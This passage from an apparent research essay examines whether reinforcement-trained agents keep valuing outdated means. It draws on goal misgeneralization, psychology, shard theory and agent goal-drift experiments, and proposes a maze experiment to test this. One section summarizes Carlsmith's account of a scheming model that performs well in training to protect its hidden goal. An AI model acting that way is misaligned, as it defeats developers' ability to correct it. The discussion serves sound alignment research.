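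| Goal in itself | Keeps fetching keys | Works out the route | Keeps going |

Watching the chest distinguishes a mistaken belief from the other three explanations. The new route distinguishes a goal from both a stale estimate and a habit, and the costly trips distinguish a stale estimate from a habit.

These are idealized cases. In a neural network, further training can change the weights behind a habit or a goal as well as those behind a value estimate, so the last column may not stay accurate for long. Reading the agent's value estimates would not settle which case applies either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs to the right past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the end of the level. The critic, the part of the agent that estimated values, gave its highest values to positions touching the wall.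 But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor, the part that chose actions, kept it running past the wall all 114 times it got there.

### Can a means become an end?

The psychologist Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor may go to sea to earn a living, then become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A miser may learn thrift in hardship and keep hoarding after the hardship is over, as Depression babies are popularly thought to do.

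The everyday examples are weak evidence, because the sailor may have found other pleasures at sea unrelated to wages. Experimenters had more control in the animal studies that Allport cites. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it "for a time" after learning a short one. In another study, an experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries into a film. A month after the experiment began, these rats still cleaned their ears much more than other rats did, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. But the first habit was temporary, and Allport notes that the second study did not establish whether the habit was permanent, so both results are compatible with slow correction.

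The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice could turn a means into an end, we should most want to use our most practised skills for their own sake. Yet people mostly walk or get dressed for some other purpose. Allport replied that only skills we haven't fully mastered motivate us in themselves. A learner is eager to master driving, but an experienced driver just uses the car to get somewhere. Interests such as art and science last because nobody ever fully masters them.

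If Allport is right, an agent that has mastered fetching keys should be less likely to value them for their own sake than one still learning to fetch them. We would expect the opposite if long practice creates attachment. Allport also accepts that insight, and the tendency to drop actions that bring no reward, should remove outdated motives. He says they often fail to, but explains little about why.

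Shard theory suggests one way a trained agent could keep valuing a means after its reason has gone. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022, according to *shard theory is it true for humans*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They describe a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, move around to find it and picture where it might be, because doing so helps the baby get more. On this view, human values are sets of such learned tendencies, or shards, which become active in particular situations. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement too, so these systems might form values in a similar way.

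An active shard favours plans that used to lead to its reward, so it influences what the learner experiences next. This could protect an early valuation. For example, an agent that always carries a key would never find out that it doesn't need one. Shard theory also suggests that a valuation could disappear in one kind of maze but survive in another that resembles the original training. Bad behaviour followed a similar pattern in some of the language models.

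But an agent that overvalues keys will keep collecting them, and the wasted effort gives it evidence of its error. This makes the error easier to correct than one caused by the hot stove effect, in which a learner avoids the evidence it needs. According to the 2024 post, shard theory accounts well for conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on what people learn to value. For example, a person who learns that the chests are unlocked can conclude, without making a wasted trip, that keys are useless.

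Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a different way a goal might survive. If a model has a goal of its own and understands that training could change it, the model might try to protect that goal by performing as well as it can on whatever training rewards. Under the crystallization hypothesis, the goal then stops changing because the model already behaves almost perfectly and training has nothing left to correct.

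Carlsmith thinks strict crystallization is a lot to expect. Many different goals would give a model the same reason to behave well, so its goal could "float around" among them. Carlsmith credits this complication to Katja Grace. Training can also still change the model to earn more reward if it performs even slightly below its best.

The key-collecting agent doesn't fit this account, because it openly pursues keys and loses reward as a result. A model with a crystallized valuation would leave useless keys alone during training and collect them afterwards. To find such a model, researchers would have to test models that can reason about their own training, and do so outside the training conditions.

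### Would training remove the valuation?

The main objection to the hypothesis is that if fetching useless keys costs reward, training should steadily discourage it. A simple model shows how quickly. Suppose the agent picks up a key with probability p, at a cost of c and with no benefit. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, directly adjusts the probability of each action to increase the average reward. On average, it changes the log-odds of picking up the key, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), as follows:

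change in log-odds per step = −learning rate × c × p × (1 − p)

The change is always negative, so the agent eventually stops. But it is very small when p is close to 1, because an agent that almost always picks up the key rarely finds out what happens if it doesn't. If L is the log-odds at the start, the number of steps until the agent picks up only half of the keys is approximately:

(2L + e^L − e^(−L)) ÷ (learning rate × c)

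An agent that starts with a 99% chance of choosing the behaviour takes about 8 times as long as one that starts at 90%, and an agent that starts at 99.9% takes about 76 times as long. Halving the reward lost through the behaviour doubles the time. Training can therefore take a long time to remove a well-practised behaviour that loses little reward, even though the behaviour is not permanent.

An agent can collect a useless key and lose very little reward. Langosco and colleagues' agents discounted future reward by 0.1% per step, so a 20-step detour reduced the value of later rewards by about 2%.

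The objection also depends on the reward function being right. Marklund and colleagues point out that people who specify rewards, or provide the judgements from which a system learns them, often mix up what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. In their example, even a slight mixture of the two leads to very poor results once an agent optimizes the resulting reward function. If the reward function gives credit for keys, further training will reinforce the useless behaviour. Even a perfectly flexible agent would then learn the outdated valuation, because it is part of the reward function.

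### Do rats and people keep working for something worthless?

Psychologists test whether an action depends on its outcome by making the outcome worthless, a procedure called outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard experiment. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then either lets them eat their fill of pellets or pairs the pellets with a drug that causes nausea, and returns the rats to the lever.

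After moderate training, the rats press less for the devalued food than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for the devalued food too. This overtraining effect suggests that repetition has turned a purposeful action into a habit.

No food arrives during the test, so it measures what the rats have already learned without teaching them anything new. The experiment therefore shows that rats can continue an action after its reason has gone, before they have had a chance to correct it. A fixed valuation would have to keep the action going through repeated experience of the worthless outcome, which the experiment doesn't test.

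The effect has been hard to find in people. In a 2009 experiment, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people for one or three days to press keys for snacks. They then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The group trained for three days was less likely to cut back on pressing for that snack.

De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce a similar effect. In one attempt, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they would get no more shocks there. The extra practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed. Two of the other attempts used Tricomi and colleagues' task.

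Later attempts by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues also found no effect of extra training, but many participants in both groups kept pressing for the devalued snack. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose a simpler explanation, that some participants still wanted the food. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it during the test, so they could have been saving it for later.

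To check, they used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 students, three days of training again had no more effect than one, and far fewer students kept responding for the devalued outcome. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier studies, too, habit-like behaviour was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well.

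This is a useful warning for research on agents, because what looks like an outdated attachment may be the ordinary pursuit of something that still has value. But the human results don't show that old responses disappear. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on a practised response when they had to answer very quickly but chose correctly when they had more time, so the old response was still there and they needed time to override it.

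### What have experiments on agents found?

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a version of the devaluation experiment for AI agents. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, make the outcome worthless, and test both without feedback. They would also check whether the agent knows which action earns which outcome, and switch off the pathway that links a cue directly to a response, if they can find one. If the agent acts from habit, it should still know which outcome each action earns, and switching off the pathway should stop the useless behaviour.

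The best-known related experiments are on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, as the agent that gathered surplus keys did. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen and left the remaining chests unopened. This suggests that the agent was attracted to how keys looked rather than planning how to open chests.

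This valuation carried over to a new setting, but nothing there corrected it. The researchers also varied the training in CoinRun. When the coin always lay at the end of the training levels, the agent later ran past coins placed elsewhere. It made this mistake much less often if the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels. A little contrary evidence can therefore make the mistake much less common, at least when the agent meets it throughout training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* likewise found that a mistaken goal can survive when the levels that would expose it are rare.

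More recently, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. They told language-model agents to manage a simulated investment fund with the aim of reducing carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first as a temporary step. Once the fund reached a target size, the agents were supposed to sell their high-emission shares and return to reducing emissions.

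All four models strayed further from the original goal after a longer profit-seeking phase. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds. In the hardest conditions, however, it kept slightly more of its old high-emission shares than it should have. The other models were also worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

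The agents may simply have been continuing a pattern. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead used examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. The experiment cannot show that training fixes a valuation, because it didn't change the models' weights and a new conversation would have removed the effect.

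These were also weaker models than today's. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents in a similar trading simulation kept to their assigned goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal, they often continued that drift.

In Arghal and colleagues' study, a language-model agent sometimes picked up a useless key. This is also a weak example, because the researchers didn't first reward the agent for collecting keys and then remove the reward. It may have picked up the key because keys usually open things in the text it learned from.

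None of these experiments makes a means useful, then makes it useless and costly, and keeps training the same agent.

### A direct test

The maze with keys and chests would suit such an experiment. Researchers could divide the first part of training into two equal halves and train three groups of agents:

- The early group trains on locked chests in the first half. In the second half it looks for cheese in mazes with no keys or chests.
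- The late group does the same in reverse order.
- The comparison group looks for cheese in both halves.

The cheese mazes keep total training equal without teaching the agents anything about keys. Agents that can already find their way around will open more chests in the same time, so the researchers should also match the early and late groups on the number of chests they open with a key.

Next, the researchers unlock all the chests, subtract a small amount of reward for each key an agent collects, and continue training every group. In some rounds they remove the keys, so the agents have to open chests without one. Throughout, they pause training at regular intervals and count how many keys each agent collects in a fixed set of test mazes.

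The penalty for picking up a key must be large compared with the small bonus that many training methods, including the one Langosco and colleagues used, give for keeping actions varied. In the simplest case, with one choice and a bonus weight of 0.01, an agent that doesn't value keys will still pick up about 27% of them if the penalty is 0.01 per key, but less than 1% if it is 0.05.

The first count, taken just before the chests are unlocked, gives an estimate of λ. Let E be the number of keys the early group collects beyond the comparison group, and L the same figure for the late group. If these numbers are proportional to the weight on each half of training, the first half's share is (1/2)^(λ+1), which gives:

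λ = log₂(1 + L ÷ E) − 1

If the early group collects 10 extra keys and the late group 30, λ is 1, so recent training counts for more. If both collect the same number, λ is 0. If the early group collects 20 and the late group 10, λ is about −0.4, which would be evidence of primacy, meaning that early training counts for more. Two positions are too few to detect a sensitive period in the middle of training, so a larger study could place the training on keys in any of ten positions.

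To find out whether the valuation is permanent, the researchers need to follow the number of extra keys as training on unlocked chests continues:

extra keys = floor + (starting number − floor) × (N ÷ (N + M))^θ

N is the amount of training before the change, and M is the amount since. Without the floor, this is the curve for an old value under a falling learning rate. A floor of zero means the agent is correcting its valuation, however slowly. A floor clearly above zero would support the hypothesis, although longer training might still reveal a further decline.

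If an agent still collects extra keys, several controls would help to explain why. Researchers can copy the agent when the chests are unlocked, so every control can start from the same weights.

- To test the role of exploration, they can make one copy leave keys behind at random. If it soon stops collecting them, it had lacked evidence about the alternative.
- They can restart the learning rate in another copy. If this removes the behaviour, the problem was slow learning.
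- They can reset the last layers of a third copy. If the agent has a replay buffer, they should repeat this with the buffer emptied.
- They can train a new network on the experiences that a persistent agent collected. If the new network learns to ignore keys, the evidence was good enough and the old network had failed to use it, as in the research on primacy bias.
- They can teach the agent an unrelated task. If it struggles with that too, it has lost plasticity in general.

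The strongest evidence for a fixed valuation would be an agent that learns new tasks normally and often opens chests without a key, but still gives up reward for useless keys after ten times its original training. The three tests in the table could then show whether it values keys for themselves. If the agent stops collecting extra keys at the rate its exploration and learning rate predict, that would count against a fixed valuation. If it keeps collecting them only when it rarely tries going without a key, it is in a learning trap that its developers can break.

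The late group will probably collect more useless keys at first, because small networks readily forget earlier training when nothing protects it. Both groups should then improve if collecting the keys clearly lowers their reward and they keep exploring. Even with this result, agents could still take a long time to change when the loss of reward is small and the behaviour is well practised.

The test would require a manageable amount of compute. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. With ten agents in each of the three groups, a first stage of that length would take about 900 processor-hours, and the long correction stage would take about 9,000.

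A language-model version would need another control, because the model may already have learned from text that keys are valuable. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving an untrained copy a written account of the training. If this "told copy" also collects useless keys, the experiment cannot show that the training itself mattered. They reviewed 43 studies that described AI systems in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and none had used this control.

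They cite a human experiment by Olsson and Phelps that shows why the control matters. People learned to fear a picture of a face by receiving shocks after it, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told to expect them. All three groups reacted similarly when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, only those who had received shocks or watched someone else receive them reacted.

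### How far does the comparison with people go?

Researchers cannot rerun a Depression baby's life with the crash at age 50, so economists have to infer the effect of timing from people who also differ in other ways. With agents, researchers can change the order of experiences and keep everything else the same. They also have a complete record of the rewards, so they can check whether the agent has found a new reason to value a key, which Allport could not do with his sailor.

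People also have more control than agents in training over the evidence they meet. A cautious saver can avoid shares for years and never test whether the fear is still justified. An agent's choices also affect its experience during reinforcement learning, but developers can add the situations it avoids if they think of them.

The comparison also fails after training ends. A person keeps learning, so later years dilute an early experience. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that the 2008 crash loses about three-quarters of its weight between the ages of 30 and 60, whereas it would lose none for someone who stopped learning at 30. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights when they release it, so any outdated valuation it still has will remain, even if a little more training would have removed it.

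A released model can adapt to what it reads in a conversation, but that adaptation disappears when a new conversation begins unless the system saves notes. Saved notes can pass on mistakes as well as corrections, as the agents that continued another agent's drift suggest. Lasting correction requires the developer to train the model again, and that training will help only if it includes situations where the old means no longer works.
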